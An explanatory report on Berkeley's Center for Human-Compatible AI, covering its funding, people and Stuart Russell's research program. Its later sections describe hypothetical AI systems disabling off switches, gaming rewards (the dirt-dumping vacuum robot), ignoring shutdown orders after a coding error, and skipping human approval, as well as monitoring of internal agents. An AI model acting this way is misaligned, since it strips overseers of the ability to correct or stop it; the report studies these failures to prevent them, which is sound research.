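# The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell

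## How was the center founded, and who has paid for it?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence beneficial to people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded it in 2016 and directs it. Its affiliates include professors at several other universities. Most of its known funding has come from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

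CHAI's stated goal is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". AI researchers design machines to achieve objectives, and in the long run this work will probably produce machines more capable than humans across a wide range of tasks. Humans cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and some of those solutions may do irreversible harm. CHAI therefore wants researchers to build machines whose behavior they can prove to be beneficial, instead of machines that can achieve arbitrary objectives. However, a proof applies to a mathematical model and cannot establish that real people behave like the people in the model. CHAI partly allows for this by counting social science as part of the task, because the meaning of "beneficial" depends on what humans are like.

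The machines this argument ultimately concerns are usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Russell defines AGI as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension, a slightly stricter standard than CHAI's "wide range."

Value alignment means making an AI system's objectives agree with what people want. Russell said in October 2026 that he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an interview with the technology publication The Information. He said people have come to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

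Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from how they behave, by looking for a reward that would explain the behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and the machine searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. A robot that uses the inverse technique and watches a woman make coffee every morning can infer that she values coffee, though no one has programmed that in. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described a cooperative form of the technique, which Russell and others had just published, as an example of the center's research. This form was later called an "assistance game".

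### Russell and the field in 2016

CHAI's launch announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is dated August 29, 2016. Russell was by then a senior computer scientist with a named chair in engineering at Berkeley. More than 1,500 universities use his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity recommendation written for donors. He had also become, in Conn's words, "an increasingly strong advocate for AI safety research". In a statement at the launch, Russell said the work was in its very early stages and that he hoped to find PhD students and postdocs to carry it forward.

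There were few such people to find. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two organizations: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers on technical safety, and OpenAI had perhaps one. The spending figures are rough because they leave out mainstream computer science that might bear on safety and rest on a guess that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year. By these estimates, the grant that launched CHAI was worth nearly as much as the entire field spent in 2016, although the center would spread it over five years.

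### The launch grant

Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the new center. Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan joined Russell as co-investigators or collaborators. The funder listed four research areas they might take up.

One area was value alignment itself, for instance through inverse reinforcement learning from several kinds of source, such as text and video. Another concerned objectives that contain words like "health" or "death". Such objectives are vague because a machine can observe a patient's health only in part, and because people have never fully defined the word. The center might also study the structure of human values, including what follows from the fact that people are inconsistent and can think only so far ahead. These limits matter a good deal for inverse reinforcement learning. If a chess player blunders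 away her queen, a machine that assumes her moves always serve her goals would wrongly conclude that she wanted to lose it. The last area was conceptual and covered the properties of an ideal value system, trade-offs among different people, and whether values stay stable over a long time.

Open Philanthropy's reasons had more to do with building a field than with any of these problems. It expected a center to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it. It also thought researchers already committed to the subject might get more time for it and do better work. And it hoped a well-funded group at a major university would secure the topic's place in mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that successful attempts very commonly included funding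 new centers. This is weaker evidence for funding a center than it may seem, since unsuccessful attempts may have funded them too.

The funder's other reason for supporting the center was Russell himself. It said he appeared more focused on reducing the potential risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior, mainstream academic that it knew of, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Few people in 2016 had both his standing and his concern about these risks, so the decision to fund a center depended largely on him.

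Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. He had other funding for himself and his students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose scientific advisory board he sat on; $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this other funding was already allocated or soon would be.

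Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast, as part of an experiment in checking its own judgment. It gave a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's technical advisors considered reasonably good. CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019, so on those figures it met the spending condition about a year late and the forecast did not come true. That result depends somewhat on whether one counts money that other organizations spent on the center's behalf. The reputation condition appears to have been met. Founders Pledge, drawing on advice to donors from 2017, reported that Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy saw some evidence that CHAI was helping the technical field to grow.

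### Money after the launch

Later support reached CHAI by two routes. Some went to the university. The rest went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups. The two organizations have been close from the start: the researcher Andrew Critch took leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to help launch both, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, and in 2018 he became CHAI's first research scientist. Open Philanthropy began paying for BERI's work with CHAI in July 2017. The grants for which amounts are at hand are these:

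| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the center |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | One year of machine learning researchers, two years of support for CHAI |
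| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Renewal of the launch grant |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

Conversations with professors and students persuaded the funder that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help, and the money for engineers followed, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*. (Good Ventures is the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants.) Two more grants came at the end of that year. One was the small supplement for students and postdocs, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The other was from Open Philanthropy, which paid BERI to keep employing machine learning researchers for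 the center.

The renewal was by far the largest award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates it to January 2021. Open Philanthropy said the multi-year commitment and increased funding would let CHAI expand its research and student training. The funder changed the amount in April 2024, probably upwards. In June 2022, *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the EA Forum's effective altruism wiki, put Open Philanthropy's total at just over $17.1 million. The three grants to the university now add up to $17.7 million, which would fit an increase of about $600,000.

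After the renewal, Open Philanthropy paid for CHAI to have its own computing cluster instead of only renting time elsewhere, and then paid for its interns. The amounts in the table total a little over $20 million.

The renewal averaged $2.4 million a year, more than twice the launch grant's $1.1 million and about a third of the $7 million that Russell had said the center could eventually use. The two later BERI grants bring the average to about $2.7 million. CHAI's spending was similar. It spent $1.65 million in 2020, about a fifth less than planned because of the pandemic, and planned to spend $2.2 million in 2021. A shortage of money was probably only part of the reason spending stayed far below $7 million. At the end of 2019, the center had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges, enough for more than two years of spending. AI Impacts had pointed out in 2017 that if the new academic centers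 were slow to hire, this would limit the field's overall spending despite their grants.

### One main funder

Among its other sponsors, CHAI names the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a technology research institute of the University of California. By the EA Forum count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 by June 2022 and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $120,000, while Open Philanthropy had given about 95 percent of the total from these three funders. The count omits the sponsors that CHAI names, so Open Philanthropy's true share is lower, though still very large.

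In 2016 Open Philanthropy justified its grant by saying that it knew of no other potential funder that would consider giving substantial amounts soon, and that it understood Russell would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new money. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but the decision was months away and the competition was stiff, so Open Philanthropy set its own figure without waiting. It also argued that secure long-term support would help Russell recruit. This is a good argument for a university group, because a doctorate takes about five years and students who doubt that the money will last have good reason to choose another subject. By Founders Pledge's account, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students in the academic year 2020–21.

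Those students are the most exposed if the funder changes its mind, because a tenured professor keeps a salary when a grant runs out, while students, engineers and interns may not. In early 2017, AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" for the field in 2018, when a round of academic grants was due to end together. A center with one dominant funder faces a similar risk whenever a large grant ends.

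Dependence also makes it harder to find an independent opinion of the center. Founders Pledge called CHAI one of the best donation opportunities for people worried about AI safety, and its first reason was that Open Philanthropy recommends CHAI. The expert it deferred to, Dewey, investigated several of Open Philanthropy's grants to the center. It also cited Open Philanthropy's write-up of the 2016 grant for its statement that Russell is more focused on extreme risks than any comparable researcher. Founders Pledge disclosed all this, as well as unrelated grants it had received from Open Philanthropy. It gave other reasons too, such as papers at major conferences and the jobs that CHAI's graduates had found. Still, much of its endorsement relies on Open Philanthropy's judgment, so the two endorsements are not fully independent.

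It is harder to say whether the money has influenced the research. The 2016 write-up listed topics the center "may focus on", which left the choice to the professors, and those topics were close to Russell's existing work. Later grants for engineers, computing and interns had narrower purposes but did not prescribe results. The funder also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. Subtler influence would be hard to detect from outside, because a funder that chooses a professor for views it already shares does not need to give instructions.

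The five-year renewal ended around January 2026. As of December 2026, no public record of a successor grant has been found. There may be an unannounced grant, or an extension that lets the university spend what remains of the old one. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile continued to support at least one of CHAI's founding professors directly. Its grants list includes $775,000 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at Berkeley, not for the center, and Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* dates that grant to February 2025. CHAI still asks for support on its website, but the newest annual report linked there covers the year to May 2023, so prospective donors cannot learn from the site what has replaced the $2.4 million a year.

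## Who runs the center, and where have its people gone?

Stuart Russell directs CHAI and sets its research agenda. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, manages operations and outreach. The center's other professors run their own laboratories, with their own students and grants, and do not report to Russell.

Much of Russell's work at the center is supervision. According to CHAI's online directory, *Our People*, he advises at least eleven PhD students, five of them jointly with another professor, and mentors five of the seven research fellows. Among the fellows, Ben Plaut studies how AI models handle unfamiliar inputs, which he thinks underlies many safety failures. Michael Cohen has identified conditions under which an advanced planning agent would probably escape human control, and has designed idealized agents that avoid those conditions.

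Russell also speaks for the center in public, including before the US Senate. BERI employs an executive assistant for him, mainly to support his "AI safety research and advocacy goals", so the center evidently counts his advocacy as part of its work. Since 2022 he has directed a second center, Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. ARI, an American AI policy group, lists him as director of both.

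Nitzberg came to CHAI from industry. He began studying AI in the early 1980s as what CHAI calls a "stowaway student" at MIT, and in 1991 he wrote a Harvard doctoral thesis on computer vision and human perception. He was the founding chief executive of Blindsight, which made assistive technology for people with poor eyesight. Amazon bought the company, and he became director of computer vision products at Amazon's subsidiary A9. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a contributor's profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes him as CHAI's "founding Executive Director". That suggests he has held the job since the center's early days, but neither this profile nor CHAI's directory gives a starting date. He is also head of strategic outreach for the Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) laboratory, and he advises governments and companies on AI.

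### The investigators

A principal investigator is a professor who leads research under a grant and supervises the students and staff the grant pays for. Seven joined Russell in 2016: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths from Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern from Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan.

In September 2026, CHAI's faculty list still included all of them except Halpern. It had also added Emma Pierson, who uses machine learning to study inequality and healthcare; Serina Chang, who works on AI and public health; and Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies learning and reasoning. None of the three works mainly on the risks of very capable machines. Including them fits CHAI's view that social science is part of its task.

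The list is fairly reliable on who is affiliated with CHAI but not on what they do now. Lombrozo's entry lists her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Chang's lists her as both a Berkeley assistant professor and a current postdoc at Microsoft. The most important omissions are Dragan's senior job at Google DeepMind and Abbeel's at Amazon.

Dragan works on human-robot interaction and founded Berkeley's InterACT Lab, which designs algorithms for robots that have to coordinate with people. A driverless car entering a busy junction, for example, has to consider how other drivers will react. This is close to CHAI's central problem, since a robot can't help people without some estimate of what they want. Dragan helped advise Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the student who wrote the first papers on assistance games and the off-switch game with her, Abbeel and Russell. Open Philanthropy classed its 2025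 gift of $775,000 to her lab under potential risks from advanced AI. It also made a related grant to BERI, according to Longterm Wiki, so the lab was funded through the same two routes as CHAI.

Dragan directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile from the safety research organization FAR.AI. She may have changed jobs by late 2026, since the profile is undated. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms Like Bias*, a short summary of press coverage, describes the organization she took over as working on both present problems, such as harmful medical advice, and the safety of AGI. It also reports that she would keep spending time at her Berkeley lab.

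Abbeel works on robotics and deep reinforcement learning. He developed algorithms for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. These algorithms enabled a helicopter to perform stunts that only exceptional human pilots can manage. Apprenticeship learning is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 and later co-founded the robotics company Covariant.

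Abbeel went to Amazon in 2024, when it licensed Covariant's technology and hired the team. In December 2025 (Fortune 2025), Amazon's chief executive put him in charge of the team that builds the company's base AI model. He was to continue his robotics work there as well. In 2026 Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organization and closed the San Francisco site, but GeekWire reported that the model research would continue under Abbeel. GeekWire still described him as a Berkeley professor.

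Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, is now a professor at Princeton, according to CHAI. He compares what people do with the best possible solution to the problem they face, which is useful for a center that wants machines to learn from imperfect human behavior. He and Dragan guided work on the assistance game by two students, Jaime Fernandez Fisac and Vael Gates, together with Hadfield-Menell. Earlier solutions assumed that the person and the robot were both perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. The new one assumed that the person acts to teach the robot, and that the robot knows this and knows that the person makes mistakes. Someone making a salad might pick up the lettuce first because that reveals the plan. The results suggested that robots built on these assumptions collaborate more competently. Griffiths, Dragan and Gates also worked on a study that asked participants to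 settle conflicts between several parties' preferences. They hoped to learn what people consider fair, so that researchers could compare an AI system's decisions with it.

### Safety researchers in company posts

Two investigators at an AI safety center have thus taken senior posts at companies that build, or are trying to build, the most capable models. The main argument for such moves is that a university group can publish a method for making AI safer but can't put it into a commercial model or see how it performs there.

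Google DeepMind offers some evidence that insiders can influence a company's safety practices. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI, works on its AGI safety and alignment team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported that the team had helped to equip Google's Gemini models with probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The team also worked with Google's security staff to monitor the company's internal AI agents. It strengthened the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks, which became the first of its kind to include a section on misalignment. Over two years, the team also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research.

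This is the team's own account of its success, and it doesn't mention Dragan, whose personal influence is hard to judge from outside. It also shows how a company can change a researcher's agenda. The team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams. Shah and Farquhar argue that today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress on today's models to carry over. They may well be right, but the conclusion is also convenient for people whose employer sells Gemini.

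Abbeel's post is harder to defend on grounds of safety, because his job is to build models. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, built by the frontier research group he was appointed to lead. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, described the week's announcements as an attempt to show that Amazon could still play a part in the AI model race. Ergo is an "open-weights" model, meaning that anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and train it further. Its main attraction is that customers can adapt it to their own objectives, while CHAI exists to turn researchers away from building machines that can pursue arbitrary ones.

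Amazon sets limits through a license and an acceptable-use policy. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers who download or modify Ergo are responsible for evaluating it and making it safe. Amazon has no practical way to take back a copy that someone misuses.

How much this matters depends partly on how good the model is. On a set of software tasks that Amazon kept out of the training data, Ergo solved 65.4 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, its closest open rival, solved 58.6 percent, and Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent. Ergo did not advance the overall frontier, but on these tasks it outperforms any other model that people can run without a company watching. Open weights also have a safety benefit, because university researchers can examine the inside of an open model but not a closed one.

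Abbeel's affiliation with CHAI never obliged him to adopt Russell's program. He was an established robotics researcher before the center opened, and investigators are free to pursue other work, so Russell's opinions shouldn't be taken as those of the whole faculty. But this arrangement calls for disclosure. Abbeel's directory entry lists his old job at OpenAI but not the one at Amazon. Someone who wants an independent academic's opinion of Google's or Amazon's models could consult the directory without learning that Dragan has worked for Google or Abbeel for Amazon.

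### Where students and fellows went

CHAI lists 22 alumni, including former staff and postdocs. Nine went to companies, seven to universities and five to organizations that work on AI safety, while the last has no current job listed. Some of the best known are these:

| Destination | Person | Post listed by CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT |
| | Dorsa Sadigh | Assistant professor, Stanford |
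| | Jaime Fernandez Fisac | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Safety organizations | Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| | Adam Gleave | Founder, FAR.AI |
| | Lawrence Chan | Technical staff, METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Companies | Rohin Shah | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| | Sam Toyer | Model safety team, OpenAI |
| | Smitha Milli | Research scientist, Meta |

Shah was at DeepMind in July 2026, according to his own report. The other jobs come from CHAI's directory, which is out of date in places, so they are best treated as last known jobs.

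Only part of the credit for the three professors belongs to the center, because all three were well into their doctorates when it opened. Sadigh started hers in 2012, and Hadfield-Menell and Fisac started theirs in 2013. They have since trained researchers who came to Berkeley. Sadigh supervised Erdem Biyik, who spent a year as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan before he became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. Hadfield-Menell advised Julian Yocum at MIT, and Yocum is now a PhD student at CHAI.

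The moves to safety organizations are the clearest sign of the field-building that Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2016. Hendrycks and Gleave both began their doctorates after the center opened and went on to lead organizations that employ other safety researchers. Gates later joined Gleave's organization as head of community. Another of Russell's students, Daniel Filan, became a research manager at MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Some of these people would probably have entered the field without CHAI, since students already worried about AI had good reason to apply to the center.

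Alumni at companies do a wider range of work. Toyer's team works on safety, and Milli measures how systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm affect their users. Thanard Kurutach went to Cruise, a driverless car company. Google has the most alumni, with four of the 22, three of them at DeepMind. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's former students, is also at DeepMind, but CHAI counts him as an affiliate.

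### The workshop and the international association

Many of these researchers belong to a community that meets at CHAI's annual workshop. CHAI invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to the tenth workshop, held from June 4 to 7, 2026, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes a retreat for discussing new research questions. People without an invitation could submit a poster, and those whose posters were accepted were guaranteed a place.

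The suggested poster topics included the center's own specialties, assistance games and "provably beneficial AI". They also included guardrails for language models, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and AI governance, so the workshop served the wider field and not only those who follow Russell's approach. Discussions were under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier for company employees to speak frankly.

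Russell and Nitzberg have also both held office in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which is separate from CHAI. *Mark Nitzberg*, another undated FAR.AI profile, lists him as IASEAI's interim executive director. Someone else may have that job by now, and Russell may also have left office there.

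## What does Russell argue in Human Compatible, and does the argument hold?

Russell made the case for CHAI's research in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. He argues that AI researchers build machines on the wrong plan, and that a safe machine must be unsure what people want. His criticism of the usual plan is strong. His remedy works in small mathematical models and has done well in one larger experiment, but it requires the machine to have a roughly correct model of people, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

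According to *AI and Uncertainty*, the idea came to Russell in 2014 while he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to the piece he was about to practice. It struck him that AI should support moments like that one. To do that, designers would have to build machines that work with people toward complex, shifting goals, instead of giving a machine an objective and stepping back.

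### The standard model and its flaw

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model". People specify an objective, such as winning a game of chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. In the October 2026 interview that InternetUA summarized, he said this worked well in the laboratory because the machines there could do so little. If a robot can only roll around a lab, its designers can foresee almost everything that might happen if they tell it to go to the elevator. They can't foresee nearly as much when a machine acts in the wider world and has many more ways to reach its objective.

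The result is what Russell calls the King Midas problem. In the myth, Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turn to gold too. A machine given the wrong objective can likewise achieve exactly that objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is then to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up.

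A better reward would fix the vacuum robot, but Russell argues that such repairs can't work in general because nobody can include and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020). *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) applies the Midas comparison to badly thought-out prompts for advanced AI.

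Russell argues that a machine with the wrong objective may have a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off. If it can foresee this and can disable its off switch with little effort, then doing so makes success more likely. The argument doesn't depend on the robot fearing death, and it applies to almost any objective.

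Russell has since described another possible cause. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reported his view that a survival instinct learned from humans would give AI systems facing a general threat a reason to act pre-emptively against people. The book's remedy targets the first cause and may do less about a tendency copied from people, since that tendency need not serve any objective.

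The remedy consists of three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the machine's ultimate source of evidence about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, including the distant future. He offers the principles as a guide for designers, unlike Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which the robots themselves were supposed to obey. Under the first principle, the machine's survival has value only as a means of helping people. The second gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

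### Assistance games

The principles have a mathematical form, the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors published three years before the book. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- a set *S* of states of the world, which both players observe;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
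- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the human wants;
- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ;
- a starting distribution *P*₀ over states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The initial state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step *t*, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward *r*. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ*r* over all steps. Because the robot's reward depends on θ, which it can't see, the robot does better by learning about θ, and the human does better by teaching the robot. The designer doesn't have to program either behavior separately.

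This differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. The robot learns the human's reward without adopting it as its own, so when it sees that someone wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for that person rather than wanting coffee itself. The human can also take the robot's presence into account when acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second point with office supplies. A woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the robot initially treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it would conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that infers she is nearly indifferent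 will make 50 of each, worth 50. Efficient behavior is therefore not always the most informative.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this framework to the coffee problem. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

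Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because a human who presses it would prevent a loss of 20.

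People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below about 0.46. The robot should therefore defer even to a rather poor judge. That changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
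|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain, it has reason to defer only to a human who never errs. They modeled human error more realistically than the constant *e* above, making mistakes more likely when little is at stake, and assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions typically unrealistic and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

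Some loss of deference is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a machine permanently unsure. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, exaggerated uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

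### When the machine is confident and wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a machine's incentive to defer to people eventually disappears. Once the machine has learned all it can about what people want, a person reaching for the off switch gives it no new information, so it will act on its best estimate whatever the person does.

One reply is that a machine that has learned what people want will do it, so the off switch matters less. Preferences also change, and people meet situations they have never considered, so the learning should never be complete. This is a good reply as long as the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose the robot in the example puts the chance of a good action at 95 percent when the true figure is 70 percent, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. The robot will act at once, because the human's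 error rate is above its threshold of 9.5 percent. Acting is worth 1 to the human on average, while deferring would have been worth 5.7.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can produce such a machine. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10 percent of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates +54 instead of −50. It then takes the risky option and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that the risky option is better under every preference it considers possible. This happens 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy makes the robot worth using. Further learning doesn't help, because the robot treats the faulty formula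 as certain.

A defender of Russell could answer that the designers should have made the robot uncertain about the formula too. Carey responds that a machine can't feasibly reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers will have to take shortcuts, any of which may contain a mistake. He prefers a shutdown command that depends on one small module, which engineers can check thoroughly. In his example, a robot with a hard-coded shutdown is worth 0.9 to the human. But a hard-coded shutdown also fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works.

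This is the most serious objection to the off-switch argument, because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left wrongly specified models to future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepted Carey's point and listed corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, as an open research direction.

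### When the two sides know different things

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, doubts that people could give useful feedback to a far more capable machine. He compares it to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. In the off-switch game, this would push *e* toward 0.5, where the human's choice is no better than a coin toss. Russell's approach partly answers this, since people could judge the outcomes a machine predicts without understanding its plans. But people might not understand the outcomes either, just as the dog would hardly understand the move even after it had happened.

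*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) studies milder gaps in knowledge. Its authors are all from CHAI and include Russell. In one example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of -1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, with a payoff of -5.

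If the assistant always asks first, the woman does best to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She can then infer from the question that the code is new, and the expected payoff rises to 1.75. So an assistant may bypass the off switch half the time even though the woman is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

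Giving the human more information can make this worse. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the woman can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, under the best strategy it asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also proved that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

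In all these examples the AI skips approval because this helps the human. Letting the AI tell the human everything it has observed restores deference, because it can then always defer without loss. But letting it communicate only a limited amount may make it defer less. Designers therefore can't assume that a more helpful machine will be easier to switch off, which would matter a great deal if the machine's model had an error like the one Carey describes.

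### Learning from imperfect people

The third principle is difficult because people, like the chess player who blunders away her queen, don't always act in line with their goals. Russell answers that machines must learn how people think, including their typical mistakes, and allow for this when they infer preferences.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in practice in *AssistanceZero*. The team, which included Russell and Dragan, built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An assistant tries to help a person build a house without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. As late as 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which solved games about cooking from a set of recipes, described the field as "still far"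 from handling the real world.

The assistant had to train with a simulated person, so the team compared several models of how people build. Two models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted human actions badly. They finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Models that imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. This supports Russell's answer, at least for a task in which the researchers already knew what each person was trying to build. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows people's goals in advance, so it is harder to tell an odd preference from a mistake.

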